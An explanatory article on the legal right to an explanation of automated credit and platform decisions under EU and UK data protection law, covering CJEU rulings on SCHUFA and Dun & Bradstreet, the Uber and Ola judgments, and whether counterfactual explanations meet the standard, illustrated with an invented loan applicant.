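# The Right to an Explanation of Automated Recommendations and Decisions, and Whether Counterfactual Explanations Satisfy It

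## What counts as an automated recommendation, an explanation and a counterfactual

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit standing as insufficient. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in February 2025 that she was entitled to an explanation that would let her understand and challenge the decision, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

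The "right to an explanation" is the common name for a group of legal duties in Europe, North America and elsewhere. They require an organisation that uses software to score, rank or judge people to tell them something about how it reached its result. The duties differ in whom they bind and how much they demand. One popular way to meet them is the counterfactual explanation, which states how a person's information would have had to differ for the software to give a different result. An example is "with €1,050 more monthly income you would have been approved". Such explanations are short, and an organisation can produce them without publishing its model. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether they give people what the law entitles them to.

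### From inputs to a decision

A model here is a rule that takes information about a person (the inputs) and returns a number (the score). Developers usually fit the rule to records of past customers, so that the score tracks something the organisation cares about, such as the chance that a borrower will repay. The organisation then turns the score into a decision by comparing it with a threshold. A lender, for example, grants the loan if the score is at or above the threshold and refuses it otherwise.

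Take an invented lender with this formula:

Score = 300 + 4 × monthly net income in hundreds of euros + 5 × years at address − 30 × missed payments in the last 24 months − 1 × percentage of credit limit used

The lender approves anyone with 350 points or more. Ana earns €2,200 a month, has lived at her address for 2 years, has missed 1 payment and uses 60% of her credit limit. Her score is 300 + 88 + 10 − 30 − 60 = 308. She is 42 points short, so the lender refuses her.

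Some real scores are additive in this way. The German credit agency SCHUFA says it holds data on about 68 million people, according to the consumer federation vzbv (*Der neue SCHUFA-Score*, 2026). In March 2026 it replaced its old score with one that consumers can calculate themselves (Fiedler, *Neuer SCHUFA-Score*, 2026). The new score adds up points for twelve criteria on a scale from 100 to 999. An address gets the minimum of 0 points in the first seven months and the maximum of 94 after twenty years. A person with no payment default gets 264 points, while one who has just settled a default gets 100, rising to 152 two years later. SCHUFA doesn't calculate a score for anyone with an outstanding default.

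Other models are much harder to read. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell brought counterfactual explanations into this debate with *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from three inputs, and even that network had 941 adjustable weights. Nobody can look up what one more exam point is worth in such a model, because the answer depends on the other inputs.

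### Recommendations and decisions

An automated recommendation is a score, ranking or suggestion that software produces and that a person or another organisation may act on. An automated decision is one that software makes about a person without meaningful human involvement. The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) give a hiring example. A recruitment system that suggests a candidate for humans to evaluate makes a recommendation, but if the employer applies the suggestions automatically, "they become decisions".

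Ana's score of 308 is a recommendation if a loan officer reads it alongside the rest of her file and is free to approve her, but the same score is part of an automated decision if the refusal letter goes out without human review. The classification is harder when the officer could overrule the score but never does, because it then depends mostly on whether the officer's involvement counts as "meaningful".

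Credit agencies and banks have tended to describe the agency's score as a recommendation. The German bank OLB tells customers in its guide *Antworten auf Ihre Fragen zur SCHUFA* that the credit agency SCHUFA makes no credit decisions and that the bank usually adds data SCHUFA does not have, such as income and assets. That description does not settle the legal question, because the CJEU held in *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)* that an agency's score is itself an automated decision where the recipient "draws strongly" on it.

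The outcome is also harder to explain when a human uses a model's output to make the decision. The philosophers Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out that the person affected then needs to know how the human interpreted the output as well as how the model arrived at it. An official can misuse a sound prediction or compensate for a bad one.

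### Explaining a system and explaining a result

"How does your scoring work?" and "Why did I get 308?" are separate questions, and a good answer to one may not answer the other. In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) distinguished an explanation of "system functionality" from an explanation of a specific decision. An explanation of system functionality covers the types of data a system uses, its general logic, its purpose and its likely consequences. An explanation of a specific decision covers the circumstances of one case, such as the data the system considered about the person and how much weight each item had. An organisation can describe its system before or after it makes a decision, but it can normally give the reasons for a particular decision only afterwards.

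Ana's lender could describe its system to every applicant in advance by saying that it looks at income, years at address, missed payments and credit use. To explain her result, it must say something about her €2,200, her one missed payment and the 42 points she lacked. The distinction is less clear with a formula this simple, because Ana could work out her own result before applying if the lender published the formula in full. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi allow this exception for simple models.

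Complaints in Germany suggest that publishing the rules may still leave people without an explanation. Between March and May 2026, consumer advice centres collected complaints about SCHUFA's new score, and vzbv analysed them. One man said he got only a general explanation when he asked specific questions about his score. Another, whose rating had fallen from "excellent" to "acceptable", could not tell which factors had caused the drop or how to improve. vzbv chose these cases because they were striking, and it warns that they can't be used to judge how common the problem is. Many also concern the change from the old score to the new one, which a table of points for the new score cannot explain. Still, the complainants were asking about their own results, and general information did not answer their questions.

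### Attributions, principal reasons and counterfactuals

There are several ways to explain a single result, and they can point to different inputs even when each is correct.

A feature attribution assigns each input a share of the result. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of experts' views on what explanations European data protection law calls for, includes one for a declined loan. The model's average score for "good credit" was 0.7, the applicant's was 0.32, and the attribution shows how much each input raised or lowered the applicant's score relative to the average. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) explains that many attributions are additive like this one, meaning that the shares sum to a fixed total.

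A widely used way to compute the shares is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed it as a general measure for models under the name SHAP. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) applies the idea to refused borrowers. One starts from a reference applicant who passed, swaps in the refused applicant's inputs group by group, and records how far the score moves at each swap. One then averages these movements over every possible order of swapping. If φⱼ is the number of points that input j costs the applicant, f the score, x the refused applicant and r the reference, the shares account for the whole gap:

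Σ φⱼ = f(r) − f(x)

The order of swapping makes no difference in Ana's formula, because each input contributes separately, but it does in other models. Suppose the lender also subtracted 20 points whenever a missed payment and credit use above 50% occurred together. If the reference applicant had neither, whichever of the two inputs was swapped second would account for all 20 points. Averaging over both orders would attribute 10 points to each.

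Every attribution depends on the reference. Suppose the applicants who narrowly passed at Ana's lender had the averages below.

| Input | Ana | Her points | Narrow passers, average | Their points | Points Ana loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | €2,200 | +88 | €2,500 | +100 | 12 |
| Years at address | 2 | +10 | 4 | +20 | 10 |
| Missed payments | 1 | −30 | 0.2 | −6 | 24 |
| Credit limit used | 60% | −60 | 54% | −54 | 6 |
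| Score, with the starting 300 | | 308 | | 360 | 52 |

Measured this way, the missed payment lowered her score the most. If we instead compare her with all applicants, and they average €2,900, 5 years, 0.5 missed payments and 45% use, income lowers her score by 28 points and each of the other three inputs lowers it by 15. Income now has the largest share, although neither Ana nor the formula has changed.

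Principal reasons are the main factors that a US lender must name in an adverse action notice, which the law requires after a lender refuses credit or makes certain other unfavourable credit decisions. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) traces the requirement to 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The official commentary gives two example methods for finding the reasons. A lender may pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people at or just above the passing score, or furthest below the average of all applicants. For Ana, the first method ranks the missed payment first, while the second ranks income first.

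A notice can also be vague. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, observe that a lender may write "length of residence" without saying that it was too short. They also doubt whether lenders use the two suggested methods.

A counterfactual explanation compares the person's result with the threshold. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell define it as a statement that the model returned one score because certain inputs had certain values, and would have returned another if those inputs had been different and everything else had stayed the same. Ideally the change is as small as possible. Ana could be told, "You were refused because your monthly income is €2,200. If it had been €3,250, you would have been approved." The extra €1,050 adds 42 points to her score, bringing it to exactly 350.

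From the counterfactual, Ana learns how much income would have been enough, which the list of reasons leaves out. But it doesn't mention her missed payment, which counted most against her when she was compared with applicants who narrowly passed. Removing the missed payment would have raised her score only to 338, so that change alone would not have reversed the refusal. Barocas and colleagues see principal reasons more as a justification, showing what counted against the applicant, and counterfactuals as guidance for next time. They find no natural way to choose between the two.

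Several counterfactuals can be true of the same refusal, so whoever writes the refusal letter can choose the ones that suit the decision-maker. This is called selective disclosure. A counterfactual also describes the model, which may be wrong about the world. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell give the example of someone who believes a woman is trustworthy because she is a Capricorn. "If she were not a Capricorn, he would not trust her" correctly explains his belief, even though the belief is unfounded. An explanation that correctly describes how a model behaves is called faithful, even if the model is bad.

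### What explanations are for

Whether an explanation is good enough depends on what the person needs it for. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argue that counterfactuals could help with three aims: understanding why a decision was reached, having grounds to contest it, and knowing what to change to get a better result in future. Later researchers have mostly accepted that counterfactuals help people know what to change, but have questioned whether they provide grounds for contesting a decision.

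Understanding depends heavily on the audience. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), which works through a credit-scoring example, argues that most technical explanation methods serve mainly the staff who build and improve models, and are hard to make intelligible to lay people. A chart of Shapley values may be just what a developer needs and mean nothing to Ana, but she can follow the sentence about €3,250 without knowing any of the formula.

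Recourse is what a person can do to get a better result in a future decision. Counterfactuals seem most useful for recourse because they name a target, but they assume that everything else stays the same, and in life one change often brings another. Barocas and colleagues describe a worker who raises his income by changing jobs and so loses his length of employment, which the model also counts. Similarly, if Ana moved to another city for a job paying €3,250, she would have done what the letter described, but her years at address would fall to zero, her score would be 340, and the lender would refuse her again.

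Contestability is a person's ability to challenge a past decision on grounds that should trigger a review. For Huang and Grote, those grounds must show a serious possibility of error, but they need not be strong enough to overturn the decision. They separate this from the wider question of whether an organisation should use the model at all, which experts have to answer based on the model's record across everyone it scores. They also distinguish contesting a decision from seeking recourse, where a person accepts the refusal as correct and cooperates with the lender. Someone who contests a refusal suspects a mistake, and the lender may prefer that she not find one. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* (2026) makes the same point about incentives and concludes that counterfactuals and other common explanation methods are of limited value for contesting decisions.

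Ana's letter shows why. If she earned €3,300 and the lender had misread her payslip, the sentence about €3,250 would alert her to the error. If instead the missed payment belonged to another customer with the same name, the sentence would not reveal the mistake, and she might spend a year trying to earn more. The Austrian phone customer may have been closer to the second case. Her credit score was good, according to the academic blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), and advice on improving her finances is of little use to someone in that situation. She needs to see which data the agency used about her and whether they were right.

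## Deciding whether a duty to explain applies and who owes it

In the European Union, whether Ana can demand an explanation of her refusal depends mainly on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's general law on personal data. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions but does not mention explanations. Articles 13, 14 and 15 contain the duties to inform and refer back to Article 22.

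Article 13 covers data that an organisation collects from the person, such as the income Ana enters on her application. Article 14 covers data obtained elsewhere, as a credit agency's data usually is. Article 15 lets a person ask for information later. All three require the controller to disclose that it makes automated decisions of the kind Article 22 describes. "At least in those cases", it must also give meaningful information about the logic involved and about what the processing means for the person.

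The words "at least" suggest that other cases might count. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, makes that reading hard to defend, because the court assumed that people could not claim this information from a company that makes no automated decision. An organisation therefore has to settle whether Article 22 applies before it considers counterfactuals or any other explanation. If the article does not apply, Article 15 still entitles people to see the personal data it holds about them. That could expose a missed payment that belongs to someone else, but it would not tell Ana how many points the payment took off her score.

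### The three tests

Article 22 applies when three conditions are met: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects for the person or affects them "similarly significantly".

The GDPR does not define "decision", and the CJEU reads the word broadly. The regulation's preamble gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. The court has held that the word can also cover calculating how likely someone is to repay, so a credit score can be a decision even before anyone has refused credit.

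The word "solely" causes most of the disputes, because few organisations admit to having no human in the process. Zwenneblog (2022), a Dutch blog on privacy law, quotes guidelines from the EU's data protection regulators, which say that a decision is not solely automated if a human reviews the result and takes other factors into account in the final decision. The blog adds that the human's part must be more than symbolic, so a decision still counts as solely automated if the person who signs it looks only at the score.

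A decision has legal effects when it changes a person's rights, for example by withdrawing a benefit from an authority. A refusal of credit may not change the applicant's rights, but it can still affect her to a similar degree. The sum need not be large, since the Austrian phone customer won her right to an explanation over a contract worth €10 a month.

According to the CJEU, Article 22 also prohibits such decisions in principle, whether or not the person objects. It allows exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law that protects the person's interests, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must let people obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The duty to explain an automated decision still applies when an exception makes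 it lawful.

### The SCHUFA ruling

The woman whom the court calls OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it would not say which items it had used or how it had weighted them, because it considered these trade secrets. It also argued that it only passed on information and that its clients made the decisions.

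OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected her complaint in June 2020, and she took the matter to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether a credit score could itself be an automated decision. The CJEU answered on 7 December 2023, more than five years after her complaint.

On the first of the three tests, the court found the concept of a decision wide enough to include a score. It dealt with the second, "solely automated", in a single paragraph, since nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person from their data. The third, significant effect, was less straightforward because a score has no effect on anyone by itself. The court relied on the Wiesbaden judges' finding that an insufficient score led banks to refuse "in almost all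 cases". Where the recipient "draws strongly" on the score in this way, producing the score is already an automated decision, and SCHUFA makes it.

The CJEU gave a practical reason for this result. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, OQ could not have demanded the logic of the score from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would have decided nothing. She might have had a claim against the bank, but the bank generally does not know how the agency calculates its scores. The court called this a gap in legal protection and saw a risk that organisations would get around Article 22 by splitting the work between them.

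So a company that only makes recommendations can owe an explanation. The ruling concerns credit agencies, but its reasoning seems to fit other businesses that sell assessments of people, such as a firm that rates tenants for landlords. It fits less well where a vendor only supplies software. If Ana's lender buys a scoring model and runs it on its own applicants for its own purposes, the lender is the controller and owes the explanation. The lender will then need a contract that obliges the vendor to provide the necessary information, because the court was worried about this kind of gap and is unlikely to accept the vendor's refusal as an excuse.

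However, whether a score counts as a decision depends on how the recipient uses it, which the agency may not know and cannot fully control. The court said that the score played a "determining role" but set no percentage for "draws strongly". An agency that wants to know its duties has to find out what its clients do with its scores, and it can avoid those duties only if the clients actually exercise their own judgment.

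The ruling also called the legality of scoring into question, because SCHUFA now needed one of the exceptions. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that the German statute on scoring could provide one, because it regulates how scores are used, not how they are produced. The CJEU left that question to the national court. Germany's Federal Court of Justice issued judgments on SCHUFA in 2026.

### Uber, Ola and token human review

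In the SCHUFA case, the human worked for a different company from the one that produced the score. Often the software and the human reviewer are in the same organisation. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined that situation more fully than any other court on 4 April 2023, eight months before the SCHUFA ruling, when it decided three cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola.

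Two of the cases concerned the platforms' everyday operations. Drivers who had worked for Uber in the United Kingdom asked about the systems that match drivers to passengers and set fares in advance, and about how their average ratings were calculated, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the case. The Ola drivers also asked about ride allocation, as well as a "fraud probability score" and an "earning profile" that the company kept on them, according to WageIndicator. The other Uber case concerned drivers whose accounts the company had deactivated for alleged fraud, which cost them their income from the platform.

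The court held that assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers, calculating fraud scores and deactivating accounts on suspicion of fraud were all automated decisions. Losing one ride to another driver or getting a slightly lower fare is trivial, but the same systems act on a driver all day and together determine what he earns. The fraud score, like SCHUFA's score, is an assessment that somebody may act on later.

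Uber's main defence in the deactivation case was that its staff had reviewed the drivers' files. In February 2021 the Amsterdam District Court declared, in a ruling that Zwenneblog quotes, that Uber's decisions about alleged breaches of its terms were automated, but a month later it accepted in another deactivation case that Uber's staff had been sufficiently involved. The Court of Appeal rejected the defence, finding that the review had been little more than symbolic. There had been no personal contact with the drivers, according to WageIndicator, and Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge its reviewers had.

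Uber probably could not have satisfied the court without changing the procedure itself. A reviewer who never hears the driver's side has only the material that the software flagged, so she has little basis for reaching a different conclusion. In *Uber judgment*, the Serbian law firm BDK Advokati reads the ruling as specifying what genuine human involvement should include. That may overstate the ruling's reach, because a Dutch appeal court does not bind courts in other member states, and the finding depended on Uber's failure to prove its case. But an organisation elsewhere would be unwise to assume that its own courts will be more lenient.

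In a note on the three judgments, *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, Metikoš (2023) observes that the drivers obtained most of what they had asked for. The companies had to give them meaningful information about the logic of the systems. In substance, this meant the main factors and the part each played in the result, but the companies did not have to disclose the source code. Ola had already received an order of this kind in March 2021, which van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) describe as the first time a Dutch court recognised a right to have the logic of a fully automated decision explained. According to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), the Court of Appeal would not let the companies use trade secrecy to withhold information relevant to explaining the decisions.

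In October 2023 a court found that Uber had not complied with the April judgment in the case of two dismissed drivers, one from Portugal and one from the United Kingdom. Eurofound reports that the court ordered the company to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each day of delay.

Drivers have also begun to invoke Article 22 as a ban on some automated decisions. In a Dutch class action, the foundation WIE International claims that Uber breaks the law by setting drivers' pay and allocating rides automatically. If it wins, Uber could not cure the breach by explaining its decisions better, and would have to find an exception or change how it makes them.

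### The United Kingdom's replacement for Article 22

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, which took effect in February 2026. Under the new wording, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. Anyone who applies this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. Ministers can also decide by regulation whether particular kinds of involvement count as meaningful.

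The Act drops the general ban. A British lender may refuse applicants automatically on almost any ordinary legal basis, and the old kind of restriction now applies mainly to decisions that use specially protected data, such as health or ethnic origin. However, the lender must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. People also keep the right to ask for meaningful information about the logic. A company that lends in both Dublin and Belfast therefore faces much the same question about when it must explain its decisions, but quite different rules on when it may automate them.

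The position of credit agencies is less certain in the UK. Its courts may take the SCHUFA ruling into account but need not follow it, because the CJEU gave it after the Brexit transition had ended. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, wrote its AI guidance on human review under the old Article 22, but the guidance deals with the same problem. The regulator expects reviewers to weigh additional factors and to have the authority and competence to go against the system's recommendation, and it doesn't count routine approval as human review.

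### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The EU may amend Article 22. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. It would replace the individual right at the start of Article 22 with a statement that significant decisions may be based solely on automated processing where one of the existing exceptions applies. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, criticises the move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

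The exceptions would be almost the same, but courts take notice of how a rule is framed. In its SCHUFA ruling, the CJEU described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, and rewording it as a permission for companies would invite a narrower reading.

The more concrete change concerns contracts. A lender currently has to argue that automation is "necessary" for the contract, which is harder to argue if its own staff could assess the application. The Commission's text would allow automated decisions even when a human could have made them.

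The member states, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, want to keep the prohibition. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note from April, describes a compromise that keeps the structure of the current article but adopts the Commission's point about contracts in the preamble. The Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft from May, again begins with the individual's right not to be subject to such decisions and keeps all three tests. If that wording survives, the duty to explain would apply in the same cases as now. Lenders would find it easier to automate lawfully, so there might be more decisions to explain.

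Another part of the package could matter more to people who ask for explanations. The Commission wanted to let controllers refuse an access request, or charge for it, where the person abuses the right for purposes other than protecting their data. A lender could try this against a rejected loan applicant who plainly wants the information to sue over the decision. The Council of the EU would instead require the controller to demonstrate an abusive intention, which is considerably harder.

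None of this is in force, so for now an organisation should apply Article 22 as it stands. The Council of the EU announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations between the institutions can start only when the European Parliament also has a position (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Two parliamentary committees published a joint draft in June that largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Parliament's talks have since stalled over a split within its largest group, the European People's Party, according to *Digital Omnibus* by the Swedish employers' federation, Svenskt Näringsliv.

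### Ana's refusal under three procedures

Suppose first that the lender's software compares Ana's 308 points with the threshold of 350 and sends the refusal letter by itself. This is the GDPR's example of an automated decision, so the lender owes her an explanation. The lender also needs an exception, and will probably say the decision was necessary for the contract she applied for. If a credit agency had calculated the 308 points, the agency would also owe her an explanation of the score, since the lender's refusal followed from it. In the UK, the lender would owe the explanation but would not need the exception, because the software's four inputs are not specially protected data.

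Suppose a loan officer reviews each application after it is scored and before the letter is sent. She opens each file, can approve anyone, and in the past year approved 3 of the 900 applicants who scored below 350. This low rate counts against the lender but is not conclusive, since an officer may agree with a score because it is usually right. How she reached the other 897 refusals matters more. If she spent a minute on each and saw only the score and the four inputs, the Amsterdam judgments suggest that her review was symbolic and that the refusals were solely automated.

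If an outside agency had calculated the score, the officer's diligence might not matter. An insufficient score led to refusal in almost all cases, as the Wiesbaden court had found with banks, so the agency's score would very probably be a decision in itself. It is unclear whether the same argument works when the lender calculates the score in-house. The CJEU's reading of "decision" would allow it, but the court was worried about a gap in protection in cases with three parties. Here the lender both knows the logic and makes the refusal, so Ana's better argument is that the officer's review was a formality.

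In the last version, the officer reads Ana's bank statements, calls her about the missed payment and considers how secure her job is. The officer approves a fair number of people with scores around 308 and turns down some who passed. If she refuses Ana after this review, the refusal is not solely automated, so Article 22 gives Ana no right to the logic of the score. Ana can still ask for her data. She may also have a claim under the EU's newer laws on AI and consumer credit, which apply under different conditions.

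The lender should check that every applicant gets this treatment. Many organisations let software reject the weakest applications so that staff can concentrate on the rest. If this lender's system rejected everyone below 250 points before the officer saw their files, those refusals would be automated decisions, however carefully she reviewed Ana's file. Ana cannot see any of this. Uber lost partly because it could not show what its reviewers had done, so a lender that wants to rely on its officer's judgment should record what she looked at besides the score, and why she agreed or disagreed with it.

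## What EU data protection law requires the explanation to contain

Once Article 22 applies, Ana's lender must give her information about the logic of its automated decision, but the GDPR gives few details of what that information must contain. Articles 13(2)(f), 14(2)(g) and 15(1)(h) use the same wording to require the controller to disclose that it makes such decisions, give "meaningful information about the logic involved", and set out "the significance and the envisaged consequences of such processing for the data subject", the person whom the data describe.

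These articles do not mention a right to an explanation. The right appears in Recital 71, part of the regulation's preamble, which lists safeguards that should accompany automated decisions: human intervention, a chance to state one's view, a way to challenge the decision, and the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". Article 22(3) makes the first three binding but leaves out the explanation.

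Under Article 13, the lender must inform Ana when it collects her data, before it has decided anything. If she makes a request under Article 15 after the refusal, the lender has one month to answer, or up to three if the request is complex. Article 12 requires every answer to be concise, transparent, intelligible, easily accessible and in plain language.

### The dispute of 2017

The year before the GDPR took effect, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued that these provisions did not give people a right to have a specific decision explained. They reasoned that a recital helps courts interpret the articles but cannot create a right by itself, and that the European Parliament had wanted the explanation in the binding text but the final version left it in the preamble. Article 13 applies before there is a decision to explain, and since Article 15 repeats the same words, they concluded that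 Article 15 also covers only how the system works in general. On their reading, the lender could answer Ana's request with the leaflet it gives to every applicant.

In *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017), Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that "meaningful" means meaningful to the person concerned, who is usually no expert. In their view, the information must at least enable people to exercise their other rights, including the right to contest a decision. They also doubted that explaining the system can be separated so neatly from explaining a decision. If a program always gives the same output for the same inputs, anyone who has a complete description of it and knows the inputs can work out the result.

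Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi were right about the drafting history, but their argument from timing is weaker than it looks because the same words can require different information before and after a decision.

Neither side had to decide whether a counterfactual would be enough. Later that year, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed that organisations should offer counterfactuals regardless of what the law required.

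### CK and the two credit ratings

The CJEU settled the dispute over whether the right exists in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), its ruling on the Austrian phone customer, whom it calls CK. After the operator refused her, CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic of its assessment. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to tell her anything more.

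In October 2019, the Federal Administrative Court ruled against Dun & Bradstreet, finding that CK could not understand from the company's answer how her score had come about. The company had told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The judgment became final, but Dun & Bradstreet disclosed nothing further, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the company had done enough.

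CK sued again, and the administrative court in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what the company had to hand over. For Ana's loan, the expert's list would include her four inputs, the complete formula, the points she received for each input (+88, +10, −30 and −60) and any ranges within which the lender treats different values alike, such as rounding income to the nearest €100. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the answer.

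The Vienna court had reason to insist on checking, because the information Dun & Bradstreet gave CK showed that she had very good credit standing, yet the assessment behind the refusal treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

### The procedure and principles actually applied

The CJEU began with the word "meaningful", whose equivalents differ between the official languages. The Dutch and Portuguese versions use words meaning "useful", the Romanian version uses "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish versions emphasise importance. The English and German words can mean either intelligible or valuable. The court treated these meanings as complementary, so an explanation that is easy to read is still inadequate if it tells the person nothing of value.

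In paragraphs 55 and 56 of the judgment, the court held that the right, in the case of automated decisions, mainly serves to let people state their view and contest the decision, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons for it. For Ana, this means an explanation that helps her dispute this year's refusal. She may also want to know how to get approved next year, but the court did not mention that kind of recourse in those paragraphs.

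In paragraph 57, the court used Recital 71 to interpret Article 15(1)(h) and found "a genuine right to an explanation", which settled the 2017 dispute over whether such a right exists. The right covers both how the mechanism works and the result it produced for the person, so a general description of the mechanism is not enough.

In paragraph 58, the court said the controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the specific result. A clear description of some other calculation, which CK seems to have received, does not meet this requirement. A lender that explains Ana's refusal with a simplified model, built only to imitate the real one, risks a similar failure if the two models disagree about her.

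In paragraph 59, the court said that neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. It therefore rejected a central item on the Vienna expert's list. A court might not consider Ana's formula complex, since it has four terms and she could check it with a calculator, but a lender that sent it without comment would still risk failing to meet the requirement. The court relied on guidelines from the EU's data protection regulators in saying that controllers should find simple ways to convey the rationale behind a decision or the criteria they used.

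Under paragraph 61, the explanation must let the person understand which of her data the controller used. The court added that the complexity of the processing does not excuse the controller from this duty. A lender that uses a neural network it cannot explain would therefore be in breach, even if the network is accurate.

According to paragraph 63, people who want to check whether their data are correct can use a separate right, in the opening words of Article 15(1), to see those data. CK could also demand the credit profile that Dun & Bradstreet had produced for the phone operator, because the profile is personal data about her.

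The court held in paragraph 65 that if the real assessment differed from the favourable result Dun & Bradstreet had shown CK, the company's explanation had to cover the difference. This is a demanding rule for any organisation that shows customers one score and uses another. If Ana had seen a rating of "very good" in the lender's app a week earlier, the lender would have to tell her why the same data then produced a refusal.

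The Vienna court had asked whether an explanation must include at least seven specific items, such as how each input influenced the rating and where the inputs came from. The CJEU set a general standard instead of a list, so national courts have to decide case by case whether an explanation was good enough, and a controller cannot be sure in advance whether its explanation will suffice.

### Paragraph 62 and the counterfactual

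The court gave one example of an explanation that might meet the standard. In paragraph 62, it wrote that for profiling like that in CK's case, the Vienna court "could, inter alia, find that it is sufficiently transparent and intelligible" to tell CK how far a variation in her data would have changed the result. The judgment does not use the word "counterfactual", but a counterfactual explanation is an obvious way to provide this information.

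A lender that wants to send only the sentence about €3,250 can make a respectable argument from this passage. The court used the word "sufficiently" and mentioned nothing that the controller would have to add. It had just rejected formulas and step-by-step accounts because they were too long and hard to follow, and those objections do not apply to a single sentence. It had also endorsed "simple ways" of informing people and declined to require the further items on a detailed list put to it. It would be strange for the court to pick the example in paragraph 62 if that example were inadequate.

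The opposing argument starts with the same sentence. The word "could" leaves the finding to the Vienna court, and "inter alia" indicates that other findings might also be open to it. The Court of Justice limited the remark to "profiling such as that at issue", so it may not extend to dismissing a worker or deactivating a driver's account. The Court's formal answer also requires an explanation of the procedure and principles, without mentioning variations in the data.

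"Transparent" and "intelligible" come from Article 12, which governs the form of an answer. The court described the required content separately, as the procedure and principles actually applied. On this reading, a counterfactual is clear enough under paragraph 62, but the lender must still identify the data it used under paragraph 61, and the sentence about €3,250 identifies only one of Ana's four inputs.

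This second argument seems stronger, mainly because of the purpose the court gave the right. If the lender mentions only Ana's income, she may not discover that the missed payment was another customer's, and so may be unable to contest the refusal. Still, the court left room for a judge to accept a less complete explanation, particularly where the person already has a full copy of her data and knows which items the lender used.

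The disagreement also shrinks if one takes the court's wording literally. It referred to the *extent* to which a variation would have led to a different result, which suggests more than a single statement about one input. A different result need not be an approval, either, since a different score is also a different result. Ana's lender could write:

> We used four pieces of information about you: your monthly income (€2,200), your time at your current address (2 years), your missed payments in the last 24 months (one), and your credit use (60% of your limit). These gave you 308 points, and you needed 350. You would have reached 350 with €1,050 more monthly income or with credit use of 18%. Without the missed payment, you would have had 338.

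The letter is still short, but it names every input, so it satisfies paragraph 61 much better than the single sentence. It also includes a variation that would not have reversed the decision. A customer who has never missed a payment would notice the mistake at once. Experiments, which the court did not discuss, are needed to establish whether people in general use such statements to contest decisions.

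### The German SCHUFA judgments of October 2026

Germany's Federal Court of Justice, its highest civil court, applied the CJEU's standard on 21 October 2026 in four cases against SCHUFA (I ZR 227/25 to I ZR 230/25). SCHUFA won all four appeals, according to *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026). The Federal Court set aside the Dresden Higher Regional Court's orders that SCHUFA explain its scores more fully. It sent the cases back to Dresden for a new hearing, where the claimants may still get their explanations.

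*Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the facts of the leading case. In October 2023 SCHUFA sent a man a table of the scores it had passed to its clients over the previous twelve months. For each score it gave the probability that he would meet his obligations, a rating level, and a risk rating for each type of data, such as past payment problems or the length of his credit history. The probabilities it had sent to one bank ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%, and the letter gave no reason for the differences.

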